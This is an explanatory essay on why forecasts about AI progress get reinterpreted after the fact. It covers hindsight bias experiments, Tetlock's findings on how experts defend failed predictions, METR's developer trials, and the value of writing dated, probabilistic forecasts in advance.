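# Why AI forecasts get revised after the fact, and what writing predictions down in advance achieves

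## What does it mean to revise a forecast after the fact?

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will do, or be able to do, by some future date. Researchers, company executives, investors, officials and volunteers on public forecasting websites all make them. Many come due within a year or two, and a good share of those turn out wrong because AI advanced faster or slower than the forecaster expected. Some people then change their minds and say so. Others come to believe they had expected the result all along, or explain why it does not count. People call all of these responses "revising a forecast", but only some of them help anyone forecast better next time.

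A proper forecast, or prediction, has a date and ideally a probability, a number between 0 and 100% for how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Many remarks about the future have neither. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer that proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved it with the company's model, Claude. One reader can now take Tao's remark as a prediction that AI would fail, and another as a decent description of what the AI went on to do. Because the remark had no date, no probability and no mention of AI, neither reader can show the other to be wrong.

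### What people forecast

Forecasts are easiest to check when they predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people guessed, around the start of 2025, how high the best scores would be by the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2% when the survey opened and 24% soon afterwards, once OpenAI had announced its o3 model. The median guess for the end of the year was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

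A milestone forecast predicts whether an event will happen. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, published several for 2026 in pairs. Each pair has an easier task that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In one pair from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the easier task is organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests from start to finish, and the harder one is doing the same for a wedding with 100 guests.

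Other forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a knowledgeable human needs, not the time the system takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, run the AI system on the tasks, and fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

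A system with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do every two-hour job. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cites a METR rule of thumb that a system completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Forecasters usually project the horizon forward using its doubling time, which Wiblin puts at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. A one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in a year if it doubles every four months, but to only a little over three if it doubles every seven.

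Finally, a timeline is a person's spread of probabilities over the dates when some level of AI might arrive. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several rival definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who answers one question in January and the other in June can appear to have revised their forecast by 69 years, even if their views haven't changed.

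### Medians, resolutions and surprises

People like to reduce a timeline to a single year. Two common choices are the mode, which is the most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years and never. The mode is 2027. The chance that AGI has arrived is 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. The forecaster can truthfully give either year when asked for "your year".

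In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes off during 2027, roughly the year its authors thought most likely. Months later the group released a new model, and several newspapers reported that it had moved its forecast later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers compared the old most likely year with new figures based on medians. This overstated the change, though the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

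Once the date comes, somebody has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and they call the rules they write for it beforehand the resolution criteria. Even careful rules can fail to settle the question. One question in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April, and Epoch AI reports that the question ended without an answer. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast was ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit".

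In forecasting, a surprise is an outcome the forecaster had given a low probability, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on the public site Metaculus still expected one around 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users don't update their old forecasts, so true expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. But in December 2024, Matt Schwartz had bet at even odds on a proof by the end of 2026, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is at least half. A single surprise doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, because even when someone's probabilities are sound, the events they put at 10% happen about one time in ten.

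### Four answers to one question

In an invented case, a researcher tells a conference in January that AI is "years away" from keeping a small company's books without help. In September, an AI system does a bakery's accounts for a full quarter, and an accountant who checks them finds nothing wrong. A journalist calls the researcher for comment.

She might say, "I thought this would take years, and I was wrong. I now expect AI to do most routine bookkeeping by the end of next year." That is an update, a change in a stated probability or date in response to new evidence. It is the only one of her answers that is plainly good practice. Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, have committed to regular updates. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before. Admitting shock is a start, but an update also requires a new forecast. In Hindustan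 Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the Riemann proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than an earlier AI result, but he did not say what he now expects.

The researcher might instead tell the journalist, "I've been saying for a while that this was close." She may sincerely remember half expecting the bakery in January. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Her memory is wrong, and because she doesn't see that her forecast missed, she can't learn from the mistake.

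Or she might defend her view by saying, "Yes, it did the books, but engineers spent four months fitting the system to that one bakery. Left to itself it is still years away." She still accepts unaided bookkeeping as the test, and is explaining why what happened in September doesn't change her view. If the engineers really did spend four months on it, this is a fair answer, because she had said "without help", but it is a poor one if she would have found a similar reason whatever the system had done.

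Or she might change the test: "Bookkeeping was never a sign of intelligence. The real test is whether an AI can tell the owner whether to open a second shop." She no longer treats bookkeeping as a measure of anything important. This too can be fair, since a test can turn out to be a poor measure. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that AI developers used for years. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the model GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. People who trust MMLU scores less after hearing this are responding to new information about the test. All the researcher has learned about bookkeeping since January is that a machine can do it. People disagree about whether that alone is a good reason to think less of bookkeeping, but her case would be stronger if she had raised her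 doubts before the bakery.

### What the journalist cannot know

The phrase "years away" is so vague that the journalist can't tell what forecast a researcher had in mind. Two researchers might both have used it in January, one privately giving the bakery result a 5% chance within the year and the other 35%. Both would have been honest, since both thought it would probably take longer. If both say in September that they were not all that surprised, the researcher at 35% is reporting accurately and the one at 5% is showing hindsight bias, but their public words are identical on both dates. The journalist also can't tell whether the complaint about the test is a doubt the researcher has held for years or one she found that morning. Even the admirable answer is hard to check, because a researcher who says she has brought her forecast forward by two years may never have had a date in mind.

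Suppose she had written this in January: "By 31 December an AI system will complete three months of accounts for a company with fewer than 20 staff, with no human help after installation, and an independent accountant will find no material error: 5%." The journalist could then see that the result surprised the researcher, that she had ruled out human help from the start, and that she had picked bookkeeping as the thing to watch. They might still argue about what counts as installation. The 5% would also be useful to the researcher. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who has urged people to make predictions of this kind, points out that stating your confidence lets you see afterwards whether you were confidently wrong or only guessing.

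Real records are usually less complete. In January 2026 Wiblin said that fully automated AI research would be a shock in 2027, was imaginable in 2028 and began to look plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he went through the year's evidence item by item and moved each of those steps a year earlier. Anyone can compare the two statements, which isn't possible with most commentators, but "imaginable" and "plausible" could each mean 5% or 30%. Professional AI forecasters have gaps in their records too. The AI Futures Project could find no numerical forecast by Kokotajlo from before 2018. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and no longer remembers exactly why.

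Optimists can give the same four answers. Say a company founder promises in January that AI will take over small firms' bookkeeping "this year", and by December it hasn't. He can move the date back and say what the delay taught him. He can recall having always said two or three years. He can defend the forecast by saying that the technology was ready but customers were slow, which may well be true. Or he can point to a program that sorts receipts and say that this was what he meant. An optimist who changes the test in this way makes it easier to pass, whereas a sceptic tends to make it harder. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did better by grading their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which they could do because it contained dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so what the scenario had fitted into a year was taking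 about 18 months. A preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

### Whom to believe next

Revising forecasts after the fact matters because people decide whom to believe about next year partly by who was right about last year. Superforecasters, for example, are generalists whose views on AI get attention because they have forecast accurately in tournaments, not because they are experts in AI. Nobody can have such a record on AGI yet because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it has not arrived, and skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. Forecasts of nearer events are still the best evidence of whom to believe.

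A dated record can also make a biased forecaster useful, because readers can work out how to correct for the bias. They couldn't do this for someone who only ever says "soon". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the leaders of AI companies a little too optimistic. Todd therefore reads their "six months" as six to 18 months.

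Such a person may still end up with the better reputation. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit each time the market falls. Honest people can do something similar by accident. In a comment on the post, Zack M. Davis says that people who can argue for their views can argue almost as easily that events surprised their side less than the other side, even when neither side predicted those events.

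A single correct forecast may be luck. How much credit it deserves depends on how many people were making predictions, as the forum post *The possibility of no good amazing forecasters* points out. If 1,000 people each guess the results of seven coin tosses, about eight of them will get all seven right, and news outlets are more likely to interview those eight than the other 992.

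## Why does an outcome look obvious once it is known?

The researcher who remembers half expecting the bakery result is showing hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied for about fifty years. Much of their work goes back to two sets of experiments on Israeli students in the early 1970s. The experiments had nothing to do with AI, but the students, like AI forecasters, were judging single events that nobody can rerun to find out how likely they were.

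### A war with four endings

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a 150-word account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them would have known about. The account said that the Gurkhas were few but brave and that the mountains suited their raids. The British commanders had learned to fight on open plains and suffered several minor defeats. The account didn't say how the war ended. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Four other groups read the same account with a sentence added that stated one of the endings as fact, then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the account. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four read something false.

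| Ending | Average probability from readers told no ending | Average probability from readers told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each of these groups had 20 readers. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, using 367 students in all. In all 24 comparisons, readers who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability than readers who didn't know, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, so a 20% chance (odds of one to four) became a 33% chance (one to two).

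The readers also rated how much each detail in the account had mattered. One detail was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who thought the British had won rated this detail 5.8 out of 7 on average. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who knew no ending gave it 4.3.

Learning how a war ended is a reason to reconsider what was likely, so the results so far don't clearly show a mistake. Fischhoff therefore told 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than readers who didn't know it. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students at other universities who hadn't been told the ending. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

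People make this last kind of guess whenever they say the experts should have seen something coming. A reader who knows that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November will probably find Terence Tao's remark in March more short-sighted than it would have seemed at the time.

### Remembering Nixon's trips

The Gurkha readers were judging somebody else's war, whereas *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) tested whether people misremember their own forecasts. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students didn't know there would be a second round. Two weeks or less after a trip for some, and months after for others, the researchers asked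 them to give the same numbers again or, if they couldn't remember, the numbers they would have given before the trip. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

A total of 116 students answered both times. Among those whose memories leaned one way or the other, about three-quarters remembered giving events that had happened a higher probability than they had actually given. The share was 67% when the two rounds were about two weeks apart and 84% when they were months apart. Students' memories of the probabilities they gave to events that hadn't happened were less distorted. Only 57% of students leaned towards remembering too low a number, which could easily be chance.

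Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, almost none had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. He decides that next time he will be ready for anything with a 50% chance, and is surprised again when the next 30% event happens.

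The students who had made forecasts remembered them with much the same bias as people who had never given any numbers and could only reconstruct what they would have said. The forecasters would have needed to see their old questionnaires to find out what they had really thought.

### Three ways of having known it

Psychologists still use both methods. In the memory design, the same person gives a probability before the event and tries to recall it afterwards, as the students did with Nixon. In the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome guess what probability they would have given without knowing it, and the researcher compares their guesses with the estimates of people who don't know the outcome. Most people who claim to have foreseen an AI result are making the second kind of guess, because they never gave a probability they could recall.

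*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), argues that people can make three different mistakes when they look back on a known outcome. The researcher in the bakery case could make any of them.

She might say, "In January I told people there was a good chance of this." That is a distorted memory, and a recording from January would disprove it. She might say, "With so much money going into AI, it was bound to happen." This is a claim about the world, that the result was inevitable, and she could make it while admitting that she had not expected it. Or she might say, "I could see it coming", which is a claim about her own insight. Roese and Vohs call this foreseeability. In their account, a person who thinks she saw the result coming will usually also think it was bound to happen, but a person who thinks it was bound to happen may not think she saw it coming. They acknowledged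 that they had only a little experimental evidence that the three can occur separately.

A written forecast can correct someone's memory of what she predicted, but it may leave her believing that the outcome was inevitable. If the researcher finds a note in which she gave the bakery result 5%, she can no longer say that she predicted it. She can still believe that it was inevitable, and conclude that she was a fool to miss it, or that her colleagues were.

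### How the outcome changes the memory

In January the researcher had evidence on both sides. AI systems were getting better at spreadsheets every few months, but they also lost track of long jobs, and small firms keep receipts in shoeboxes. The news in September reminds her of the progress with spreadsheets but not of the obstacles. According to Roese and Vohs, new information strengthens memories that agree with it, while memories that disagree stay dormant. In one experiment they describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen mostly had thoughts about the company that fitted the news. When the researcher tries to recall her January opinion, she rebuilds it from what comes to mind, which is now mostly the progress with spreadsheets.

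Once people know an outcome, they look for an explanation, and the better the story that leads to the outcome, the more inevitable it seems. Before an event, people can see that many causes might lead to many results, but afterwards they trace the one result they know back to one or two causes. Fischhoff compares this with solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

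Finally, she notices how easily the explanation came and takes that as a sign that the result was predictable. Psychologists have tested this by asking people for either two or ten reasons why something happened. Two reasons come easily and ten do not, and the people asked for only two showed more hindsight bias. When people had to explain how things could have turned out differently, giving two reasons reduced the bias more than giving ten. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame the ease or difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. So people were relying on the feeling of ease more than on the reasons. That feeling is a poor guide to whether an AI result was predictable, because anyone who reads the news can get a fluent explanation written by somebody else within a day.

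Motives also affect how obvious an outcome looks. People like to think that the world is orderly, and they like to think well of themselves. Roese and Vohs suggest that the second motive can make an outcome seem either more or less obvious, depending on whether the person had any control over it. Someone whose own project fails tends to say that nobody could have known, which clears them of blame, while a spectator tends to say, "I knew it." If they are right, an investor who has lost money on an AI company will claim to be surprised and a columnist who only watched will claim to have foreseen it, though both may have thought the same thing beforehand.

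### When people stay surprised

People might expect a really shocking event not to look obvious afterward. If the researcher dropped her coffee when she heard about the bakery, it seems she should remember that she hadn't expected the news.

People sometimes remember that an outcome surprised them. A surprise makes them look for an explanation, and if they find one, the event stops seeming surprising. They can then end up with more hindsight bias than they would have had about a dull result. An unlikely event also leaves more room for error, because a remembered forecast of 5% can rise much further than one of 95%. Fischhoff's results fit this pattern, since the less likely an ending seemed to readers who didn't know it, the higher its estimated probability rose among readers who believed it had happened. But if people find no good explanation, the event still seems strange, and they remember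 that it surprised them. If this account is right, Jonathan Keating's shock at the Riemann proof should last about as long as the proof remains hard to explain.

The bias can also reverse, so that people remember giving an event that never happened a higher probability than they did. In February, 41 students had made forecasts for both of Nixon's trips. Among those whose memories erred more in one direction than the other, about 60% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things that did not happen. Fischhoff and Beyth had not predicted this result. They suggest that, because the trips became known for how little came of them, students remembered being surprised that an agreement had not materialised and inferred that they must have expected it. They also offered other explanations. For instance, students may have forgotten that Nixon might have cancelled the trips, a possibility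 that had made every outcome less likely in February. Still, a much-advertised AI product that is never released could have a similar effect, with people remembering more confidence in it than they had.

### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is fairly small on average. Researchers usually measure it with a statistic called *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers within a group. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and got a *d* of 0.39, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier combined 122 studies and called the effect small. They found a correlation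 of 0.17, which is equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.35, close to the later estimate.

The true figure may be even lower for AI forecasts, because they are about real events and few people who argue about them are neutral about the outcomes. Guilbault and colleagues found a larger bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, and a larger bias for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

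An average can hide big errors about long shots, though. Suppose the researcher gave the bakery result 5% in January. If knowing the outcome doubles the odds, as it did on average for Fischhoff's readers, she will now remember giving it about 10%. But Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the probabilities their students remembered giving to events that had happened, and on that line an original 5% becomes a remembered 56%. Few of the students' long shots came true, so that end of the line rests on few answers, and forgetting also pulls low numbers upwards. These experiments don't settle whether her error would be trivial or enormous.

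Attempts to repeat the classic study have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reran the experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore the ending. With 890 people, they found a *d* of 0.60, well above the usual figure. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their pooled *d* across all comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, from 2024. Both failed studies also looked at symptoms of depression, and they may belong to a single project.

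Hartmut Blank and colleagues, quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, now think that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. In a study of 351 scientists, they found that registering predictions in advance had no bearing on how expected the results later seemed. It is safest to treat hindsight bias as a common tendency that doesn't affect everyone after every surprise.

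### Isn't this just learning?

Some of what looks like bias may be good sense. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next is blue seems to be 50%. The next ball is blue, so anyone who started with no idea of the mixture should now think the chance of blue was more than 50% (57% if every mixture was equally likely at the outset). By the same reasoning, a person who sees an AI system do a bakery's books has learned something about how hard bookkeeping was all along.

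In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) had 300 people estimate the sugar content of various foods, learn some of the true figures, try to recall their first estimates and then estimate some new foods. Hindsight bias was associated with learning. The researchers see the bias as a by-product of the way people take in useful knowledge, whereas most earlier researchers saw it as simply an error.

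They may well be right about where the bias comes from, but a memory can be false even if a reasonable process produced it. The Nixon students had to recall what they had written on a questionnaire, and nothing Nixon did in Beijing could change those answers. Fischhoff's readers were told to ignore the outcome and mostly couldn't. A reader raised the same objection in a comment on *Hindsight bias* (2007), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was told that it is fine to update on what such situations are like, but not to conclude that the outcome should have been obvious to someone without the new information.

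What happened at the bakery gives the researcher good reason to raise her estimate of the chance that AI will handle payroll next year, but it doesn't justify remembering her January estimate as higher than it was.

### The programmers who felt faster

Researchers rarely record what people expected from AI, what those people later thought had happened and what actually happened, but METR recorded all three in a 2025 trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of about five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each of nearly all the tasks.

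For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. When METR asked them after the study how much AI had helped, their answers implied 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes. The study had only 16 programmers, so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving implied by their answers after the study.

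METR asked the programmers how much AI had helped them, not what they had forecast. Their mistake therefore wasn't strictly hindsight bias, because they weren't misremembering an earlier opinion. They had failed to notice that the opinion was wrong, so people's impressions of AI are a weak way to resolve forecasts about it.

Hindsight bias is more of a danger for people who read about the trial. Once they know that AI slowed these programmers down, they can easily think of reasons, and the result can seem obvious. The programmers knew their own code extremely well, fewer than half of them had used the main AI tool before, and the projects had high standards. METR had also asked outside experts for forecasts, after describing the trial to them in detail. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39% and the machine-learning specialists by 38%. The experts could have thought of the same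 reasons, but on average they still got the direction wrong.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results were also consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More programmers now refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very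 weak evidence of how much more.

It can now seem obvious that the slowdown was temporary, just as it could seem obvious in the summer of 2025 that AI slows experts down. The programmers' original forecast of a 24% time saving was wrong for the early-2025 tools it was about, even though it looks better now than it did then.

### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

METR had numbers from before and after, but people arguing about old AI timelines usually have less evidence, as in a dispute on the forum LessWrong about the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wrote a report on AI timelines with a median of around 2050. Yudkowsky argued strongly against such dates. One critic complained that, after several years of fast progress, he was repeatedly calling the people who had believed those dates total fools.

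In Yudkowsky's defence, he objected to the 2050 estimates before the recent progress, so he isn't inventing his disagreement after the fact. A person can also think someone else's date is badly supported without having a date of his own. Yudkowsky says his own position was that he didn't know, and he has long told people to stop swapping personal timelines.

The critic replied that Yudkowsky had still implied a forecast. Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI would end the world by 2030, and had posted a remark about young children not living to see kindergarten. He had also attacked long timelines far more often than very short ones. The critic thought this evidence suggested a median of about 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity. The critic saw a nearly even chance that such AI will arrive only after 2037, in which case Cotra's explicit forecast would turn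 out better than Yudkowsky's implied one. The critic also credited Cotra with resisting people whose dates may prove much too early.

Neither side can use the report to settle what the staff as a whole believed, because it gives one employee's estimate and her colleagues may have disagreed. A median of 2050 is also compatible with a real chance of such AI in the 2030s or sooner, so someone who remembers the organisation as relaxed about AI and someone who remembers it taking early dates seriously could both cite the report. Fast progress since 2020 makes 2050 look sillier now than it did then, and might lead someone who believed it to remember having had doubts. Hindsight could also make Yudkowsky's "I don't know" sound more like a warning of early arrival than it did when he said it. The event they are arguing about has not happened yet, so for now each side is judging the other against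 its own current forecast.

In a discussion of the title of *AI 2027*, Yudkowsky said he had thought from the start that it would hurt the authors' credibility, but hadn't bothered to tell them. Someone on the team answered that they would probably have changed it if he had, and he conceded that not telling them might have been a mistake. Another participant asked which title the team member had wanted. The team could check, because they had held a survey at the time. One member's first and second choices had both included the year 2027, and the only title that person now preferred had come third.

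## How do forecasters explain a miss, and when are they right?

A forecaster can remember a prediction accurately, admit that it failed, and still keep the belief behind it, as long as she has a reason why the failure doesn't count against that belief. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such reasons from experts on world politics in the 1980s and 1990s. People who have been wrong about AI now give most of the same reasons, and some of theirs are good.

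### Wrong, and nearly as confident

Tetlock asked specialists for forecasts about five years ahead and went back to them once the outcomes were known. In 1988 he asked about the future of the Soviet Communist Party, around the same time about white minority rule in South Africa, and later about Canada and other countries. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he reported how the experts later rated the soundness of their reading of the situation on a nine-point scale. Depending on the topic, average ratings ranged from 6.5 to 7.6 among experts whose forecasts came true and from 6.3 to 7.1 among those whose forecasts failed.

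Tetlock went on collecting forecasts for almost 20 years. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government losing strength, holding steady or gaining. According to a set of online notes on Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every answer a 33% chance. They beat a group of undergraduates. Expertise in a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

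Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their confidence after a surprise, and compared this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Suppose a specialist is 80% sure that hardliners control the Soviet party. She thinks reform has a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if she is wrong. Then reform happens. Beforehand, there was a 16% chance that she was right and reform would happen anyway (20% of 80%), and a 16% chance that she was wrong and reform would happen (80% of 20%). These chances are equal, so her confidence should fall from 80% to 50%.

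Real experts moved less than the formula required. Tetlock divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. After a surprise, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs moved 19%. In the Soviet example, a fox would end up about 62% confident and a hedgehog about 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

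The experts who defended their failed forecasts most had been the most confident to begin with or had a high need for closure, a preference for quick, firm answers. Experts who missed and didn't defend themselves lowered their confidence afterwards, but those who defended themselves strongly tended not to.

Some of this was surely stubbornness, but a person with good evidence for a theory can reasonably be confident in it and doubt that one bad result refutes it. Tetlock's data couldn't show which experts had good evidence. Open-minded experts also had a weakness. In a 2001 study with Richard Ned Lebow, Tetlock asked experts to imagine increasingly detailed ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in violence. They became less sure that peace had been inevitable, and those with a low need for closure shifted most. But because each detailed story seemed likely on its own, these experts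 also tended to give probabilities that contradicted one another. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

### The defences

Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999) lists five ways experts defended forecasts that had failed.

| Defence | How an expert on politics might put it |
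|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "Deterrence would have prevented the war, but nobody properly tried it." |
| Something unexpected got in the way | "Privatisation would have brought growth if the government hadn't mismanaged the money supply." |
| It almost happened | "The Soviet hardliners nearly succeeded in their coup in 1991." |
| Only the timing was off | "The European Union may still fall apart." |
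| The field is unpredictable | "Politics is hard to forecast, so one miss says little about my theory." |

Tetlock warned against treating these explanations as excuses, because any of them can be true. There was a coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, and with better planning it might have succeeded. Some experts who had expected white rule to survive in South Africa said it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, and there is no way to test that claim.

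In AI, arguments over whether the conditions were met are often about human help. In 2024 a Google system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best young mathematicians. But people had translated the problems into a formal language for it. A sceptic who had said that AI couldn't do olympiad mathematics by itself could fairly reply that this result didn't test the claim. That reply was no longer valid a year later, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI took the problems in ordinary English and scored higher.

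The same contest shows how selectively people use "almost". Google's 2024 system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, so an optimist who had expected gold that year could say he was almost right. In 2025 both companies' models scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. An optimist who had expected gold in 2025 was therefore almost wrong, but people seldom say this about a forecast that came true.

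Tetlock also found that experts with a strong need for closure were more likely to reject near misses that threatened a theory and to welcome those that rescued a forecast. He asked experts about historical near misses, such as whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing airfields and radar stations. The most sceptical were those who believed that other states always combine against one that grows too strong, and that Hitler's defeat was therefore inevitable. They seldom denied that Göring could have kept up the bombing, and most often argued that it would have made no difference in the end. Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, counted a near miss against herself when she called her 20% forecast about AI-written mathematics papers "beaten in spirit".

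The timing defence has a well-known example in medicine. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025, with radiologists still in demand, he told *The New York Times* that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He added that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His claim about the direction may well prove true, but without a new date it will be as hard to refute in 2035 as it was in 2025. His claim that he meant only image analysis fits badly with his advice to stop training radiologists altogether, since reading images is only part of their job. The *AI 2027* team also said that events were running late, but gave the size of the delay, so readers could work out what to expect next and check it.

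Sceptics narrow their forecasts as well. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Progress continued, and critics brought up the title for years. Marcus replied in March 2024 that the faults he had described, such as unreliable reasoning and false statements, remained. That is a better defence than Hinton's remark about images, because anyone can check that the original article described those faults. It doesn't justify the title, which led readers to expect progress to stop.

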